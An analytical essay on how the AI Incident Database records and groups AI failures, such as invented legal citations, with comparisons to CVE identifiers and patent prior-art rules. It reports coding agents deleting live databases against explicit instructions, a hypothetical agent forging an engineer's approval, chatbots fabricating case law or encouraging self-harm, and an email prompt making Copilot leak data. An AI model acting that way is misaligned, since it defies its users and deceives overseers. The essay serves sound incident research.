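The case of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, supports this caution. In December 2023, Newsweek reported an accusation that Cohen's lawyer had used ChatGPT and cited nonexistent cases. Cohen later said that he had found the cases himself with Google's Bard chatbot and passed them on. An editor who trusted the early story might have filed the incident as a variant of Mata's. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 623* lists Google as the developer.

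In the Ontario case Ko v. Li, the judge asked a lawyer whether she had prepared her written argument with artificial intelligence "like ChatGPT". She answered that her office did not usually do so but she would have to check with her clerk. In a note on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1099*, the editor explains that the judge mentioned ChatGPT only as an example, so the entry does not specify a model. The editor adds that someone other than the lawyer may have used the tool.

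Sometimes it isn't certain that anyone used AI. In Whiting v. City of Athens, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit asked two lawyers whether they had used generative AI for briefs with fake citations. They reportedly did not answer, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1447* lists the system as unknown. In LNU v. Blanche, an immigration case, the lawyers blamed typographical mistakes. The Ninth Circuit rejected that explanation and said unlicensed brief writers had probably used AI, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1571* (2026).

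Atherton and McGregor use a filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm, as a model for incident titles. The firm filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings on 9 April 2026, and opposing lawyers found errors in it. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that a co-head of the firm's restructuring group apologised on 18 April and acknowledged that the errors included hallucinations.

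The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1558* names no particular developer. It lists the firm's own "AI-assisted legal drafting workflow" as an implicated system, along with two general classes of tool. If this workflow is the relevant system, another firm's filing could never be a variant of Incident 1558, even if both firms had used the same model.

Two more cases complete the sample below. In *Incident 1184*, fictitious quotes and citations delayed a murder case in the Australian state of Victoria by 24 hours. In *Incident 1576* (2026), a judge fined five lawyers a combined $12,000 in a Kansas patent case.

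| Incident | Case | Incident date | Tool | Link chosen by editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 541 | Mata v. Avianca, New York | May 2023 | ChatGPT | None |
| 615 | Motion in Colorado | June 2023 | ChatGPT | To 541 |
| 623 | Michael Cohen, New York | December 2023 | Google Bard | To 541 |
| 1099 | Ko v. Li, Ontario | April 2025 | Unknown | None |
| 1576 | Lexos Media v. Overstock, Kansas | July 2025 | ChatGPT | None |
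| 1184 | Murder case, Victoria | August 2025 | Unknown | None |
| 1571 | LNU v. Blanche, Ninth Circuit | October 2025 | Unknown | None |
| 1447 | Whiting v. City of Athens, Sixth Circuit | March 2026 | Unknown | None |
| 1558 | Prince Global Holdings, New York | April 2026 | Unknown | None |

### Cases that could have been variants

Some cases have separate incident numbers even though the tool is known. The editors name ChatGPT in the New York, Colorado and Kansas cases above, and in the Johannesburg case. If a product with one brand name counts as one system, these four cases look like good candidates for a parent incident and three variants.

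The editors may have wanted to preserve the different consequences. In Colorado, for example, Zachariah Crabill lost his job, and a judge suspended him from practice for a year and a day. The magistrate in Johannesburg made a punitive costs order after a two-month delay. The guide's exception for distinct institutional responses would cover such sanctions.

But this exception could apply to almost every case that reaches the archive. Editors usually learn of an invented citation because a judge or an opposing lawyer has objected to it, so nearly every case includes a response to preserve. If each response justifies a new incident, editors will hardly ever use variants for court filings.

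The New York, Colorado and Kansas pages include no reason for the editors' choice, and the note on the Kansas case explains only its dates. The editors created all these records before Version 2 of the guide, so it would be unfair to expect the note that Atherton and McGregor now recommend.

Links between the records could have connected the separately numbered cases. The AI Incident Database's editors selected the Mata case as a similar incident on the pages for Crabill (*Incident 615*) and Cohen. They selected no links for the six later cases in the table, and the Mata page had no link back to Crabill or Cohen.

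Seven of the nine pages also had an automatic list of three incidents that software had matched by text similarity, but none of these 21 suggestions was another case of invented citations. Five of the lists included a 2011 incident about defamation through autocomplete, and others included Tesla crashes, wrongful arrests and a robot that fell off an escalator. The Sullivan & Cromwell page had no direct link to any of the earlier filings.

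The number of reports may be a better clue to how new a failure seemed at the time. The Mata case has 58 reports, Sullivan & Cromwell's has three, and the Kansas case has one. The clue is only rough, because famous people also attract coverage. The brief by Lindell's lawyers has 26 reports, even though it came almost two years after the judge's order in Mata's case.

### What a familiar failure can still teach

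The later cases still added information. Schwartz said he hadn't known about the danger. Sullivan & Cromwell already had policies on using AI and reviewing citations, and it acknowledged that people had not followed them. Its case is evidence that a firm can know about the danger, write rules to prevent it and still file invented material.

The firm involved also makes this example unusual. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, analysed 114 cases involving 129 firms and government entities. Lawyers practising alone made up 50.4% of the 129, and firms of two to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. The Wall Street filing shows that a large firm can make this mistake too.

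The citations also reached the courts by different routes. Schwartz and Crabill used ChatGPT themselves, Cohen was a client who sent false cases to his lawyer, and the Ninth Circuit suspected that unlicensed people had done the writing. A firm's ban on lawyers using chatbots might have prevented Crabill's mistake but not Cohen's.

One way to compare failures is to ask whether the same change would have prevented both. For a law firm, nearly all these cases look alike, because a lawyer could have looked up every citation before filing. They may differ for a developer, because a model that makes up a case may need a different fix from one that finds a real case and misdescribes it.

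The judge in Ko v. Li found both kinds of error in one document. Some of the cited cases did not exist, and others were irrelevant or misrepresented. A developer might therefore see two failure modes where a law firm sees one. The incident number identifies only the filing, so it doesn't help in choosing between these views.

### Coding agents that delete data

AI coding agents, which can run commands as well as write code, raise a similar problem. Incident 1424 is the loss of a company's production database. If another vendor's agent deleted a customer's files, the editors would normally give the case a new number, as with the Plover's crash, even if the agent made the same mistake.

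The two agents might also have made different mistakes. One could have ignored an instruction to leave live data alone, while the other could have moved files to a folder without detecting that its attempt to create the folder had failed. Both users would lose data, but the vendors would need different fixes. The first vendor might require a person to approve destructive commands, and the second might make its agent check that each step has worked before continuing.

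In version 2 of the guide, Atherton and McGregor include "AI coding assistants" as a class of system and "AI coding assistant users" as a class of harmed people. These labels would help an engineer find cases like the two deletions, but the engineer would have to read the reports to learn why each one happened.

### One number for more than a dozen fatal crashes

Conversely, one incident number can cover many events. Incident 711, on the US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance system, concerns more than a dozen fatal accidents.

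The single incident number does not mean that all the drivers died because of the same technical failure. In some crashes the car might have failed to detect an obstacle, and in others the driver might not have been paying attention. Atherton and McGregor would probably now treat the investigation as a response to the crashes. To follow that rule fully, an editor would need enough information to create separate records for at least some of the crashes.

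Incidents 434 and 145 have separate numbers and appear to involve different failures, but they could be related. In Incident 434, a car braked suddenly in a tunnel, and in Incident 145, a car mistook the moon for a traffic light. Sudden braking can have many causes. If the car in the tunnel braked because its cameras mistook a shadow for an obstacle, both incidents would involve a false detection, and an engineer might group them together even though the detections were different.

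Even people who know the records well can describe a cause inconsistently. Paeth and colleagues call Incident 145 a "stop sign misidentification" in their text, but their reference list gives it a title about Autopilot confusing the moon with a yellow stop light. A researcher who relied on the short description would look for the wrong failure.

The same failure can fall into different categories depending on the surroundings. CSET gives the example of a self-driving car that misses a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. It calls the result a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear, and a harm issue if the junction is empty. An engineer would want to fix the same fault in all three cases.

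### Labelling technical causes

Researchers who want to group incidents by cause need labels that are separate from the incident numbers. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which Nikiforos Pittaras and McGregor published in 2022, was designed for this. An annotator records what the system was supposed to do, which technical methods it used, and which technical failures contributed to the harm. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential" and records the reasons for the choice with the relevant passages from the reports. Others can upgrade or downgrade a label as the evidence changes.

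This would work fairly well for invented citations. In the Mata case, an annotator could record a known goal (legal research), a known method (a large language model) and a known failure (producing false text). In the Sullivan & Cromwell case, the firm acknowledged hallucinations, so the annotator could mark the failure as known even though the product is unknown. For Whiting v. City of Athens, the annotator could mark the same failure as potential. A researcher could then find all three cases together, without anyone guessing which tool the lawyers used.

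The main practical limit is the time annotation takes. By 2024, annotators had applied the taxonomy to 188 of more than 750 incidents, about a quarter of the archive. None of the nine pages in the table above displayed the taxonomy's labels.

The labels would also omit much of what distinguishes the legal cases. "Produced false text" describes the output but doesn't explain why the model invented a case instead of reporting that it had found none. Nor does it cover the lawyer's failure to check the citation or the failure of the firm's review. The label might be enough for a developer, but a law firm would want to group the cases by what went wrong in its own office.

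Paeth and colleagues point out that a system may go through several versions during a long incident, each with different methods and possible failures. An annotator would then have to give one incident several sets of causes, and a researcher could not easily tell which set led to a particular harm.

Misuse is even harder to classify. Atherton and McGregor distinguish failure, misuse and security as ways of analysing an incident, and they accept that a deepfake scam can be misuse even if the tool worked as designed. When a criminal clones a grandson's voice to deceive a pensioner, the harm results partly from how well the tool imitates him. Paeth and colleagues suggest that the taxonomy need not cover such incidents, which is reasonable for a taxonomy of technical causes but leaves researchers without a way to group them.

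One alternative is to treat a missing safeguard as the failure. Two scams would then belong together if both criminals had used products that let anyone clone a voice without proof of consent. This grouping might be useful to the companies that make such products. But it requires deciding which safeguards they should provide, and it wouldn't help much with scams where the criminal had modified the software to remove the safeguards.

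### Giving each flaw its own number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which Paeth and colleagues say helped to inspire the AIID, gives each known software vulnerability an identifier so that everyone can refer to it consistently. A vulnerability keeps the same identifier no matter how many times attackers exploit it, whereas the AIID's editors number the harmful events.

The organisations that assign CVE identifiers generally give two flaws separate identifiers if someone could fix one without fixing the other. A flaw in shared code normally gets only one identifier, even if many products contain that code.

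If the same approach applied to invented citations, ChatGPT and Bard would probably get separate identifiers, because OpenAI could change its chatbot without Google changing its own. The four ChatGPT cases and Cohen's case would have two numbers between them instead of five. Several legal research products could share one identifier if they used the same underlying model and the fault lay in that model.

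This approach also needs the name of the tool, or at least of the model behind it. Without that name, nobody could reliably assign an identifier to the flaw in Ko v. Li, or even be sure that a flaw existed. The editors' refusal to guess therefore causes the same difficulty here as in the variant test.

It is also unclear what would count as fixing the flaw. A software company can often change the faulty code and tell users which version is safe. A new language model may invent citations much less often without stopping altogether. If it still does so once in 100,000 answers, a developer might call the problem solved, but courts would still find false citations if enough people used the model.

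Separate identifiers for each vendor could make an old failure look new. Engineers at a third company might find no identifier for their own chatbot and conclude that nobody had reported the weakness, even though both ChatGPT and Bard were known to have it. They would need a broader category for language model behaviour as well as an identifier for each product's flaw.

CVE-style identifiers would be most useful for incidents in which someone can identify a specific fault in a specific product. They would not cover every incident. A voice-cloning tool that works as intended may have no vulnerability that could be given an identifier, and a lawyer's failure to check a brief is not a flaw in a chatbot.

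### Facts that nobody can recover

Incidents can be grouped by cause only if the cause is known, and public reports often leave it out. Paeth and colleagues argue that even a law requiring companies to report incidents would not completely solve this problem. Developers may not know how a customer has modified their system or what information it received. Logs may be corrupted, deleted, or missing the important inputs and outputs.

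The missing log could matter a great deal for an invented citation. If a legal research tool searched a database and found nothing, the model may have made up a case. If the search returned a real case, the model may have changed its name or misreported the decision. The lawyer's brief could look the same either way, so without the log an engineer would not know whether to work on the search or the model.

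The causal question also depends on what the lawyer would have done without AI. For Mata the answer seems easy, since Schwartz would hardly have made up six cases himself. It is less clear for the brief by Lindell's lawyers. The judge attributed its errors to either improper use of AI or gross carelessness, and a careless lawyer can produce a defective citation without a chatbot.

A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017. CSET did not attribute the crash to the train's AI because staff had failed to deploy the brakes after a maintenance check, an error that would have caused the crash whatever the AI did. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief has also made a human error, but in Mata's case the AI had supplied the false material.

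### How far annotators and software agree

According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two CSET annotators classified each incident independently before a peer review. They had to say whether the technology was linked to the harm, and could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". Whiting v. City of Athens would fit "maybe", because the lawyers never said whether they had used AI.

The annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than tangible harm. CSET describes an AI camera meant to follow the ball at a Scottish football match that kept following a referee's bald head instead. Some people might see this as an inconvenience, while others might think the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. Court filings are open to the same kind of disagreement. A $5,000 fine is clearly a financial loss, but damage to "judicial integrity", which the editors list in several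 of these records, is much harder to assess.

Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and repeated revisions reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. They do not give an agreement rate. The site has a separate set of labels for "Annotator-1", so a researcher with both annotators' individual answers might be able to calculate one. Even high agreement would be weak evidence that the labels were correct, since two people can draw the same wrong conclusion from the same incomplete article.

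Software can classify incidents much faster, but it is not obviously more consistent. Six of the nine pages in the table above had machine-assigned labels from a taxonomy of AI risks developed at MIT. Five of the six had the label "false or misleading information", but Ko v. Li had "lack of capability or robustness".

The labels for the main cause varied too. The software chose "AI" for Mata, Crabill, Cohen and Whiting, but "Human" for Ko v. Li and the Australian murder case. This field records which cause the source presents as the main one, so some of the variation may reflect how people described the cases. Still, it is odd that the software chose "AI" for Whiting, where the lawyers would not say whether they had used AI, and "Human" for the Australian case, where the lawyer apologised for errors that AI had reportedly generated.

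A researcher who filtered for false information with AI as the main cause would have found only four of these six very similar cases. Six records are too few to estimate an error rate.

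## What a search of the database can show about novelty

When a company calls an accident unprecedented, a reader can search the AIID for an earlier case. Inferring what people knew from the results takes some care, because the editors' rules are for deciding whether the archive already covers an event. Patent examiners do a similar job for inventions, and their rules are a useful comparison because they specify what an earlier document must contain.

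### How patent examiners test for novelty

Prior art is the patent-law term for what was publicly known before a claimed invention. Under the US statute, an invention is not new if, before the application's effective filing date, somebody had patented it, described it in a printed publication, used it in public, put it on sale or otherwise made it available to the public. The earlier disclosure can come from any country, according to *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013), part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners.

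An earlier document "anticipates" an invention, and so defeats the patent, if it discloses every element of the claim, arranged in the same way, and enables a skilled reader to make the invention without "undue experimentation". Suppose someone claims a kettle with a thermometer in the lid and a switch that the thermometer controls. An old article about a kettle with a thermometer but no switch does not anticipate the claim, and an examiner can't supply the switch from a second article. The two articles together might still show that the invention was obvious, but that is a separate reason to refuse a patent.

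Two plant cases in the USPTO's *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* (2024) illustrate the second condition. In one, catalogues had printed colour pictures of a breeder's roses more than a year before he applied for a patent. The court held that the pictures did not put the roses in the public domain, because other breeders could not reproduce them without information about grafting. In the other, publications describing a cotton variety counted as prior art, because its seeds were already on sale and a skilled reader could buy and grow them.

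### How much of the test an incident record can meet

Atherton and McGregor call the AIID a "selective, evolving public record" and warn researchers against treating it as a complete census of AI harm. They don't offer it as a register of known failures either. Their publishing checklist has a "Novelty" item, but an editor checks it off by confirming that the archive doesn't already contain the event as an incident or variant.

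A claim that a failure is new has several elements, usually a kind of system, a mechanism and a harm. An incident record can meet some of the patent test for such a claim. Its reports are normally public documents with publication dates, and they usually identify the harm and at least the type of system. They more often omit the mechanism. As *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, the public databases mostly contain high-level information.

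Most records would fail the second condition. An engineer who reads a newspaper story about a driverless car hitting a fire engine learns that the failure exists but could not reproduce it, as with the catalogue picture of the rose. ChatGPT's invented references are more like the cotton, because any reader could open ChatGPT and ask for references. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot, and then nobody can repeat the old test. The AIID's variant form, which has space for inputs and outputs, would come closest to an enabling disclosure if more people used it.

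A warning probably shouldn't have to meet this condition. A carmaker that reads about the fire engine has good reason to test its own cars under flashing lights, even if the story doesn't explain how the cameras failed. Patent law allows this weaker kind of evidence when examiners ask whether an invention was obvious. They can cite a document for everything it would reasonably have taught a skilled reader, even if it does not anticipate the invention. Incident records seem much better suited to this role.

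### Does a matching record show that the failure was known?

A reviewer may find a record that seems to describe the same failure. To conclude that the failure was already known, the reviewer has to assume that the record does describe the same failure, that the event happened as described, and that the public could have read about it before the date in question.

The second assumption needs the most care, because an incident requires only an alleged harm. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to distinguish allegations, admissions, official findings, settlements and the editors' own inferences. The Mata case rests on a lawyer's admission and a judge's order, so the event and its immediate cause are well established. The record on the San Francisco ambulance is much less conclusive. A reviewer who relied on its earlier title might have cited it as proof that a stalled robotaxi can cause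 a patient's death, but the fire chief did not conclude that.

A reviewer may know that an incident happened without knowing what caused it. MIT publishes a version of the AIID that can be filtered by possible cause, so a reviewer could find many apparent matches. But a language model identifies these causes from the reports. MIT says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, and warns that some classifications will be wrong. If the reports do not explain what went wrong, neither the model nor an expert can do much more than guess.

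It seems an allegation can be enough to put a company on notice that it should investigate. If several newspapers report that the Heron cannot detect fire engines under flashing lights, its maker can hardly ignore them just because nobody has proved the cause. But the reports don't establish that the company, or anyone else, knew the mechanism. A bare allegation supports the claim that people had publicly alleged the failure by a certain date. The reviewer needs an admission or a reliable finding to say that the failure had happened, and some technical evidence to say why.

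Schwartz said he did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases, although the problem was already public. Such ignorance is irrelevant under the patent statute, where novelty depends only on what was available to the public. For an AI failure, whether ignorance is an excuse depends on how much one expects a lawyer or an engineer to have read.

### Does an empty search show that the failure is new?

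This inference is much weaker. It requires that earlier cases would have become public, that the editors would have recorded them, and that the reviewer would have found the records.

Atherton and McGregor argue that the first two assumptions do not hold in general. They expect the archive to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They think it may underrepresent harms that affect marginalised groups, happen inside private organisations or look like ordinary administration. They add that a lack of records "is not evidence" that a sector or country has no incidents.

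*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it must exist and survive, and must reach someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. The pass rates multiply, so moderate losses at each filter can leave the database missing most cases. To take invented figures, if 80% of cases passed each filter, only about 26% would reach the database, and if half passed each one, fewer than 2% would.

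Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No individual can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem. If another lender's model later failed in the same way, a search of the AIID would probably find no earlier case.

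A search of the AIID alone could miss incidents recorded in other archives. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents in which a child plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Only 47 of them, or 3.5%, came from the AIID, compared with 1,143 from the OECD's monitor and 141 from AIAAIC. The 3.5% is not a measure of the AIID's coverage of such incidents, because the archives overlap, the share depends on how the researchers assigned an event that appeared in more than one, and the OECD's automatic system sometimes creates two entries for one event. Still, a reviewer interested in harm to children would be unwise to search only the AIID.

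An empty search is some evidence that a failure is new. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find an earlier case if there was one. If a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a robotaxi collision in San Francisco has a precedent, and a careful search would have a 90% chance of finding it, an empty result should lower the reviewer's estimate to about 9%. For the credit-scoring model, the chance of finding an earlier case might be only 10%, so the same result would lower a 50% estimate only to about 47%.

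Sound methods can estimate how many failures remain undiscovered, but they need a different kind of data. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a naturalist has watched 1,000 animals and seen 12 species exactly once, the simplest version of Good's method estimates the chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species at about 12 in 1,000. The paper adapts this method to an AI system's failures. A developer chooses a tolerance (such as 1%) and an error rate (such as 5%), then tests until the procedure permits stopping. With at least 95% probability, the chance that the next session produces an unseen kind of failure is then below 1%. The guarantee holds even if the developer checks the result after every session.

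The procedure requires a random sample of tasks from the system's expected use, or from a different distribution if the developer can correct for the difference. It also requires a rule for deciding whether a failure is a new kind. The AIID has neither. Its reports come from journalists, courts and volunteers who notice unusual or serious events, and nobody knows how many uneventful uses there were for each report. Even with perfect test data, a developer would learn only which failures its own tests had not yet found, and some of those could be well known elsewhere.

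### Does a new incident number show a new kind of failure?

The editors check whether an event is new, and they have given separate numbers to many filings with the same basic failure. A new number also doesn't mean the event is recent, since the editors created the Suno record two years after the labels' complaint.

A new incident number is weak evidence that a case differs from earlier ones in a technical way. The variant rule might filter out repeats if editors applied it whenever they could, but they seem to approve few variants. The guide also allows a new number when only the actors or the setting differ. A new number is still a reason to read the record and look for a difference.

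Mengesha and colleagues use a language model to search the AIID for cases that match a predefined question, such as how often chatbots encourage self-harm. This lets them estimate whether a known harm is becoming more common, but they acknowledge that their method won't identify emerging mechanisms of harm. To find a new mechanism, someone has to notice that a case does not fit the existing questions.

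Li and colleagues suggest a more useful definition for developers. A failure can count as unseen if the measures a developer has already taken against earlier failures would not address it. A failure familiar to one company can therefore be new to another. If the Heron's maker has added a radar that detects parked vehicles, another crash under flashing lights might result from a fault in the radar, which would be a new failure for that company. The same kind of crash might be the old camera problem for the Plover's maker, which has no radar.

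### Does the incident date show when the failure became known?

According to the editor's note on the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1075*, the Japanese page for Incident 1075, a private group called Project NOLA reportedly installed live facial recognition cameras across New Orleans in early 2023. Police received automatic alerts from the cameras and used them to make arrests. This appeared to conflict with a 2022 city ordinance that limited facial recognition to investigations of violent crime and required police to report its use. The Washington Post requested public records in February 2025, and the police superintendent reportedly ordered a pause in the alerts in April. The newspaper published its investigation on 19 May 2025, and the database's editors used that date as the incident date "for convenience".

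The date is about two years after the harm began. It is much better evidence of when the public found out, though Project NOLA and some officers had known since 2023 and the reporters since at least February 2025. Reports can also differ on when the harm began. One of the fifteen on the page gives the period of use as 2022 to 2024, whereas the editor's note puts the start in 2023.

Atherton and McGregor now give editors an order of preference for dates, and the options differ in what they reveal about public knowledge:

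| Order | Date editors should use | What it suggests about public knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harmful event | The public may have learned of it much later |
| 2 | The first harm in an ongoing episode | The public often learned of it much later |
| 3 | The earliest identifiable event in a bounded series | The same |
| 4 | A lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, if the event's date is unknown | Often close to the date of disclosure |
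| 5 | The first public report of harm | The best estimate of when the public knew |
| 6 | Publication of the baseline report, the source the editor used to establish the record | The public knew by then, and perhaps earlier |

The date of Incident 1075 corresponds to the fifth option. An editor who followed the current order would first look for an earlier harm, perhaps the first arrest that court records link to an alert. Using that earlier date would make the record more accurate about when the harm occurred but less useful as evidence of when the public knew about it. The Pravda network's record is already less useful in this way, because its date is three years before NewsGuard published its findings.

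The patent rules separate these dates more clearly. A publication too late to be prior art can still be evidence that an invention was in public use earlier. Similarly, the Washington Post's investigation is evidence about what happened in 2023. But the alerts were reportedly secret, so the investigation does not show that the public could have known about them before 2025.

The incident date matters for research that compares incidents with what companies had disclosed at the time. In a set of worked examples, Allmendinger and colleagues pair each incident with the company filing in force on the incident date. This is a sensible way to check whether a company had already warned investors when the incident is a crash, but it could give the wrong result for a long, hidden episode. Suppose a company begins using a harmful system in 2023, adds the risk to its annual filing in 2024, and appears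 in a newspaper investigation in 2025. The company seems to have disclosed the risk in advance if the editors date the incident 2025, but a year after the harm began if they date it 2023.

The best argument for using dates is that each report in a record has its own publication date, and the earliest shows that the failure was public by that day. An earlier report may exist outside the archive, so a reviewer can say "by 19 May 2025" with some confidence but should avoid "first became known on 19 May 2025".

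### Why the same search can give different results

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* gives a total of 874 incidents for January 2025, while another paper gives 869. The five extra incidents may have been added between two downloads that month. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but it could matter a great deal to someone whose claim depends on whether a particular case was in the database.

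Search results can change when editors revise existing records as well as when they add new ones. Editors may add a developer's name once it becomes known, so that a search for the company returns an incident it previously missed. They may merge two names for the same company, which increases the number of incidents on the surviving page even if no new incident has occurred. They may also correct a date or redirect a duplicate record, so a reviewer who uses a date filter or an old record number may get a different result.

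Reclassification can remove a case from the search results, for example when the evidence no longer supports AI involvement. This is good editorial practice, but it means that a search in June can return an apparent precedent that a search in September does not. The statistical method of Li and colleagues assumes that a failure, once seen, stays seen as more failures are added to the history, but the AIID's editors can also remove items from the history.

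A reviewer should record the date of the search and, where possible, keep a snapshot of the database. Paeth and colleagues note that the public can download these snapshots. A snapshot lets someone else repeat the search exactly, but it may lag behind the live site, so Atherton and McGregor advise editors to check important findings against the current page. The incident pages also link to their edit history, which may help explain why a record has changed.

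A reviewer should use the newest snapshot to check whether a failure is known today, but one from about March 2025 to check whether a company could have found a case in the AIID at that time. The current site is unsuitable for the second question because an editor may have created a record in 2026 for an event in 2024. A news report of the event may well have been public in March 2025, but the company would have had to find it outside the AIID.

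### Two papers that rely on the archive

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses the AIID to argue that developers and researchers overlook some real harms. The figure of 869 incidents comes from this paper. Rao and colleagues extracted 2,863 distinct risks from model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, and compared them with 967 risks from the academic literature. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents but a smaller share of both lists of risks. They conclude that developers and researchers pay too little attention to fraud and manipulation.

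This is evidence that the risks are neglected, but not that they are new, since both lists include malicious uses. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the three sources count different things. Rao and colleagues removed duplicate risks from the model cards, so fifty cards with the same warning about voice-cloning scams could count as one risk, while fifty actual scams could count as fifty incidents. A failure that journalists often report will therefore seem more neglected than it is, even if every relevant model card mentions it.

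The classification adds some uncertainty. Rao and colleagues used a language model to assign risks and incidents to categories. When they tested it on the academic risks, which people had already classified, it was right 83% of the time. The categories it most often assigned wrongly were malicious use and misinformation, which also dominate the incidents. Rao and colleagues argue that many of these were not really mistakes, because the categories overlap. That is plausible, but the overlap also makes it harder to say precisely how much larger one category's share is than another's.

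The more modest conclusion is well supported. A few hundred documented cases are enough to show that people already use AI for fraud, and few model cards discuss risk usefully. About 85% of the risk sections were unfilled templates, referred readers to another card or otherwise lacked substance.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) makes a claim that suits this kind of evidence better. It uses reported incidents to map existing risks, assuming that the reports reflect real harms. Reporting bias could distort the relative size of the categories and leave some out altogether, but it is much less of a problem for the claim that a listed risk exists, because one well-documented case is enough to show that.

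### A search procedure for a reviewer

A reviewer who wants to check a claim of novelty could proceed as follows:

1. Describe the failure as a system, a mechanism and a harm. Write a narrow version that includes every detail of the claim, and a broad one that would cover similar products.
2. Search the AIID's incidents and issues separately. Open the promising records and check their variants, linked incidents and editor's notes.
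3. Repeat the search with former company names, product names, general classes such as "AI coding assistants", and other relevant languages.
4. Read the underlying reports. For each element of the failure, note whether the source alleges it, admits it or establishes it, and record the earliest publication date.
5. Search other incident archives, research papers and vulnerability records such as CVE, where laboratory findings are more likely to appear.
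6. Save the search terms, the date and the snapshot.

The fourth step matters because a match can mean several things. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 full matches for 2025. Six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were broader accounts that combined many cases. A safety test could show that the failure was known, but not that it had hurt anyone. Mengesha and colleagues also keep a list of partial matches, which have only some of the elements. A reviewer should do the same, because many partial matches and no full ones may mean that the description is too narrow.

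The fifth step can change the answer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records about AI agents from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and academic demonstrations. Only 184 involved actual harm. Most of the others describe weaknesses that security researchers had disclosed or demonstrated, and a search limited to harmful events would miss nearly all of these.

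### The procedure applied to a deleted database

Suppose that in December 2026 a vendor's coding agent, the Magpie, deletes a customer's live database while under instructions from the customer not to change anything. The vendor calls the failure unprecedented.

The reviewer begins with a narrow description, in which the system is a coding agent with access to a live database, the mechanism is a destructive command that violates an explicit instruction, and the harm is the loss of the data. The broad description leaves out the instruction.

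Incident 1424 in the AIID, in which a company lost its production database, is at least a partial match. The reviewer would have to read the engineer's account to see whether the agent had also gone against an instruction. If it had not, the record would still be evidence against a vendor's claim that no agent had ever deleted a live database.

The registry contains a closer match, which fits every element of the narrow description. According to Kumar and colleagues, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions not to make any. They classify this as actual harm, unlike a demonstration in which researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data but found no customers who had been harmed.

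In a November 2026 paper, Li and colleagues listed the deletion of important databases as an example of a known failure that developers can fix or plan for. This suggests that specialists already regarded the problem as familiar, though it is not evidence of a particular event. If a search of vulnerability records found nothing, that would not weaken the case, because an agent can ignore an instruction even if no one has assigned the flaw a CVE identifier.

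The reviewer does not need to know when the Replit case first became public. Kumar and colleagues had described it by September 2026, which is early enough to answer the vendor. The reviewer could write:

By September 2026, a public source had described an AI coding agent that reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025, despite instructions not to make changes. The type of system, the ignored instruction and the harm match the Magpie case. The source does not establish that the two agents failed for the same technical reason.

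If the vendor replied that the Magpie had also forged an engineer's approval, the reviewer would have to search again with that detail included. An empty result would support only the narrower statement that the reviewer had searched the named sources on a given date and found no earlier public account of a coding agent forging approval.
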